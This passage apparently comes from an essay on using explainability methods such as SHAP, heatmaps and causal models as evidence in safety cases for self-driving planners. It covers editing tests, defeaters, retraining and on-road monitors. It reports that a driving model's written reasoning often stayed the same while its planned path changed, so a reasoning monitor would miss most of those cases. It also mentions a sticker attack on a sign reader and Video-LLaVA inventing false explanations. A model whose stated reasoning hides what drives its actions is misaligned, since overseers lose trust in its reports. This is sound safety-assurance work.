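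In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) object to the form of the evidence. They derived 19 criteria from three automotive safety standards and AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on assuring machine learning. They then gave each explanation method 2 points for every criterion its output could meet in principle, 1 for every criterion it could partly meet and 0 for the rest.

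The criteria for identifying hazards include a chain of causes from an input condition to dangerous behavior. SHAP only ranks features, so it does not provide this chain. A structural causal model, which represents what affects what as a network of arrows, scored 8 out of 8 at this stage, while the best non-causal method scored 3. Under the same scheme, engineers can still use SHAP explanations in the safety case when they verify a finished model.

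All four researchers work for NVIDIA, and they scored the methods themselves. They took "causal" in the standards to require evidence about interventions, and they concede that other readings would favor causal methods less. The scores don't measure accuracy, so a causal model with wrong arrows would still get full marks.

Priyadershi and colleagues applied seven kinds of disturbance, such as fog and motion blur, to 1,996 recorded driving clips. Their fitted causal model linked only three of them to changes in the planned path at the main statistical threshold, while a direct comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. They call this comparison correlational, but it is closer to an experiment because they introduced the disturbances themselves. The editing test for paint has the same advantage.

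Aggregated explanations can therefore reasonably serve as direct support for a limited claim about a narrow domain, if editing tests support the heatmaps. For a planner that drives in many cities, the coverage subclaim by itself is probably too hard to establish.

### A source of defeaters and new tests

Engineers can use explanations to look for problems without first establishing all five subclaims, because an editing test will expose a false alarm.

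Suppose clustering groups together 40 heatmaps that concentrate on paint, and all 40 come from two of the ten crossing encounters, both at dusk. The engineers add a defeater to the safety case: "The planner may depend on paint at dusk." They then run the editing test, with its control, on all 40 frames.

If the planner still slows every time, they can close the defeater for these two encounters, but they should keep the record because other encounters at dusk remain untested. If erasing the paint stops the planner from slowing in one encounter and the control edit does not, the claim that it never depends on paint is false. A planner that depends on paint in 1% of encounters has about a 10% chance of showing this at least once in ten encounters, so the claim with a 1% tolerance could still be true, but the campaign no longer supports it.

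The engineers then have to change the system or its ODD, for example by retraining the planner, excluding dusk or adding a separate emergency brake that uses radar. Removing the encounter from the evidence would only hide the problem.

This use has the broadest support in the published work. Ward and Habli recommend explanations for finding weaknesses in the data and the model during development. Atakishiyev and colleagues expect them to help engineers find system errors and sensor faults. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a method like SHAP can identify possible triggers and help engineers decide what to investigate first, as long as no one presents it as the main causal evidence.

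They also tested SHAP on disturbed clips in which the driving model's planned endpoint moved by more than a meter while its written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP ranked the disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched cases of this kind. In one miss, a change in brightness came with a 32-meter deviation in the planned path, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth.

SHAP was applied to a separate statistical model that predicted these deviations, and that model accounted for only about 12% of their variation. The result may reflect that model's limits more than SHAP's, but it still shows why engineers should not dismiss a possible cause just because it is missing from the top of a list.

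Kuznietsov and colleagues identify "interpretable safety validation" as one of five ways in which explainable AI can contribute to safe driving. They define it as using an algorithm that people can understand to generate difficult behavior by other road users, not as validating a vehicle with explanations of its own decisions. For instance, Corso and Kochenderfer described likely failures with logical formulas about how a situation develops over time. Such a formula could specify that a pedestrian steps out less than two seconds before the car arrives.

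One study in the review comes closer to using aggregated explanations. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict collisions, then analyzed its attention maps over time to extract accident scenarios for safety assessment. Here too, the explanations led to new tests, and the evidence about safety would come from the vehicle's performance in those tests.

### A supplement to performance statistics

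*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines four categories of evidence and a framework for combining them. For a network that detects pedestrians, engineers might combine a direct estimate of its failure rate with tests for specific weaknesses, evidence that improvements made during development worked, and evidence that safeguards work on the road. A study of crossing paint is a test for a specific weakness, and its result can also change how much the engineers trust the estimated failure rate.

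Suppose the planner brakes correctly in 300 independent encounters with pedestrians, which supports a failure rate of at most 1% for that mix of encounters. The heatmaps suggest that road paint matters, so the engineers split the results and find that 285 encounters were at marked crossings and only 15 were elsewhere. Correct braking in all 15 encounters away from marked crossings is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. The explanations do not change the test results, but they help the engineers identify which failure rate should concern them.

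*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022), also from York, gives explanations this supporting role. Its example is a system that helps doctors decide when a patient can come off a ventilator. Performance tests are necessary but not sufficient, and ranked features help doctors check whether the predictions depend on medically sensible factors. The paper concludes that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

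Jia and colleagues' approach suits patient records better than camera frames, because a column such as blood pressure has the same meaning for every patient. They note that highlighted regions of an image may not correspond to concepts that people understand. For images, they recommend methods based on named concepts.

Clean heatmaps and good test results should not count as two independent confirmations if both come from the same 200 drives, because both will miss whatever those drives left out. To get separate support, the engineers could use new drives for one of the two, or edit frames to create situations that the original drives lacked.

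Some existing driving safety cases could include such evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) mentions earlier safety cases for pedestrian detection at crossings, an emergency brake called SMIRK and the trajectory predictor in Baidu's Apollo system. It argues that these approaches are not enough for driving systems that also follow spoken or written instructions, which introduce new hazards.

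### After the planner changes

Retraining can change how a model uses its inputs, as it did for the trajectory predictor QEANet, so heatmaps generated before retraining are no longer evidence about the planner in the car. Jia and colleagues advise developers to generate new explanations whenever they update a model.

The five subclaims do not all lose their support to the same degree:

- Faithfulness and sensitivity. The engineers have to repeat at least some editing tests and blind readings, because a method that worked for version 7 may miss the cues that version 8 uses.
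- Representativeness. Weather records and traffic counts remain useful, although the old recordings may no longer match the situations that version 8 meets.
- Coverage. The drives still include the same road and weather conditions, but they may not trigger all the new planner's ways of responding.
- Unchanged model. The engineers have to compare the new software with the version in the vehicles.

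The explanation analysis has to be repeated for a new version of the model, even if that version performs well on old frames, because two versions can produce the same outputs from different cues. A computer can generate the 200,000 new heatmaps, so the human reading and the editing tests will probably take more effort.

The engineers should keep every frame in which an earlier version depended on paint and test each new version on those frames. A version that passes may still use this shortcut in other frames.

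A planner's computations can also change without retraining, for example when engineers compress the network, replace the camera, or adjust the image brightness before the frames reach the network. The safety case should therefore identify the whole processing chain, and engineers should explain the version that will run in the vehicle.

Ward and Habli recommend updating the safety argument in phases, from data collection through training and verification to operation. For a planner, each phase could start with the defeaters left unresolved in the previous phase.

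### Monitoring explanations on the road

Vehicles in service encounter far more situations than a test campaign does. If 1,000 vehicles each meet two pedestrians on marked crossings per day, they have 2,000 encounters a day, compared with ten in the whole example campaign. Each vehicle could save a short recording of each encounter, and engineers could compute the heatmaps later.

To estimate how often the planner depends on paint, the engineers need a random sample of these recordings. Choosing one in 100 would give them about 7,300 encounters a year for editing tests. They could also collect every encounter that an automatic monitor flags, but they should keep those separate because they overrepresent suspicious cases and leave out any shortcut the monitor can't detect. The random sample may contain many repeated trips past the same crossings, which would leave fewer than 7,300 independent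 observations.

This evidence arrives too late for the first release. Engineers can collect some of it earlier by running the planner in the background while a human drives, although the planner's decisions then don't affect what happens next. If the manufacturer updates the planner every month, little evidence can build up for any one version.

An automatic monitor could instead react during the drive. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe one by Hacker and colleagues for traffic signs. It covers parts of the image to see which ones affect the network's output, then compares the resulting heatmap with a stored one for that type of sign. A large difference suggests that the network relied on unusual parts of the image to recognize the sign. A stored heatmap suits stop signs because they look much the same everywhere, but a street with a pedestrian has no single correct heatmap.

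The computation is also demanding. Covering each cell of a 20 × 20 grid in turn takes 400 runs of the network per frame, or 4,000 per second at ten frames per second. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that a monitor must not take too long or use resources that the driving system needs. Their 2024 review found interpretable monitors for perception and planning, but none for vehicle control or end-to-end driving.

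An experiment by Priyadershi and colleagues suggests how much a monitor might miss. They tested a driving model that produces written reasoning as it plans. The reasoning changed in 48.4% of the 19,461 disturbed cases with the largest deviations in the planned path, so a monitor that watched only for such changes would have missed more than half of these cases. A monitor in a real vehicle would have a harder task, because the researchers could compare each disturbed clip with its clean original, and no such original exists on the road.

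Finding the cause was harder still. The researchers trained a model to identify the disturbance from the driving model's behavior, and it was right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer.

Atakishiyev and colleagues also see live explanations as a way to warn the people in the car. They describe an experiment in which a small sticker made a Tesla read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. If the dashboard had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", an attentive driver could have intervened.

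But they also found that explanations in words can be wrong. They tested Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about video, on driving videos. When they asked why a car was turning left, it gave a made-up reason, although the car was turning right. In another video, the car drove through a red light, and the model answered that the light had turned green. Video-LLaVA had no part in driving these cars, so even a correct answer would not have shown how the driving system reached its decision.

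Engineers should decide before release how they will respond when monitoring reveals a problem. For crossing paint, the safety case could state that one confirmed case reopens the defeater and starts a search for similar encounters. If that search shows that the planner depends on paint at dusk, the manufacturer could stop automated driving at dusk until a new version passes the tests.
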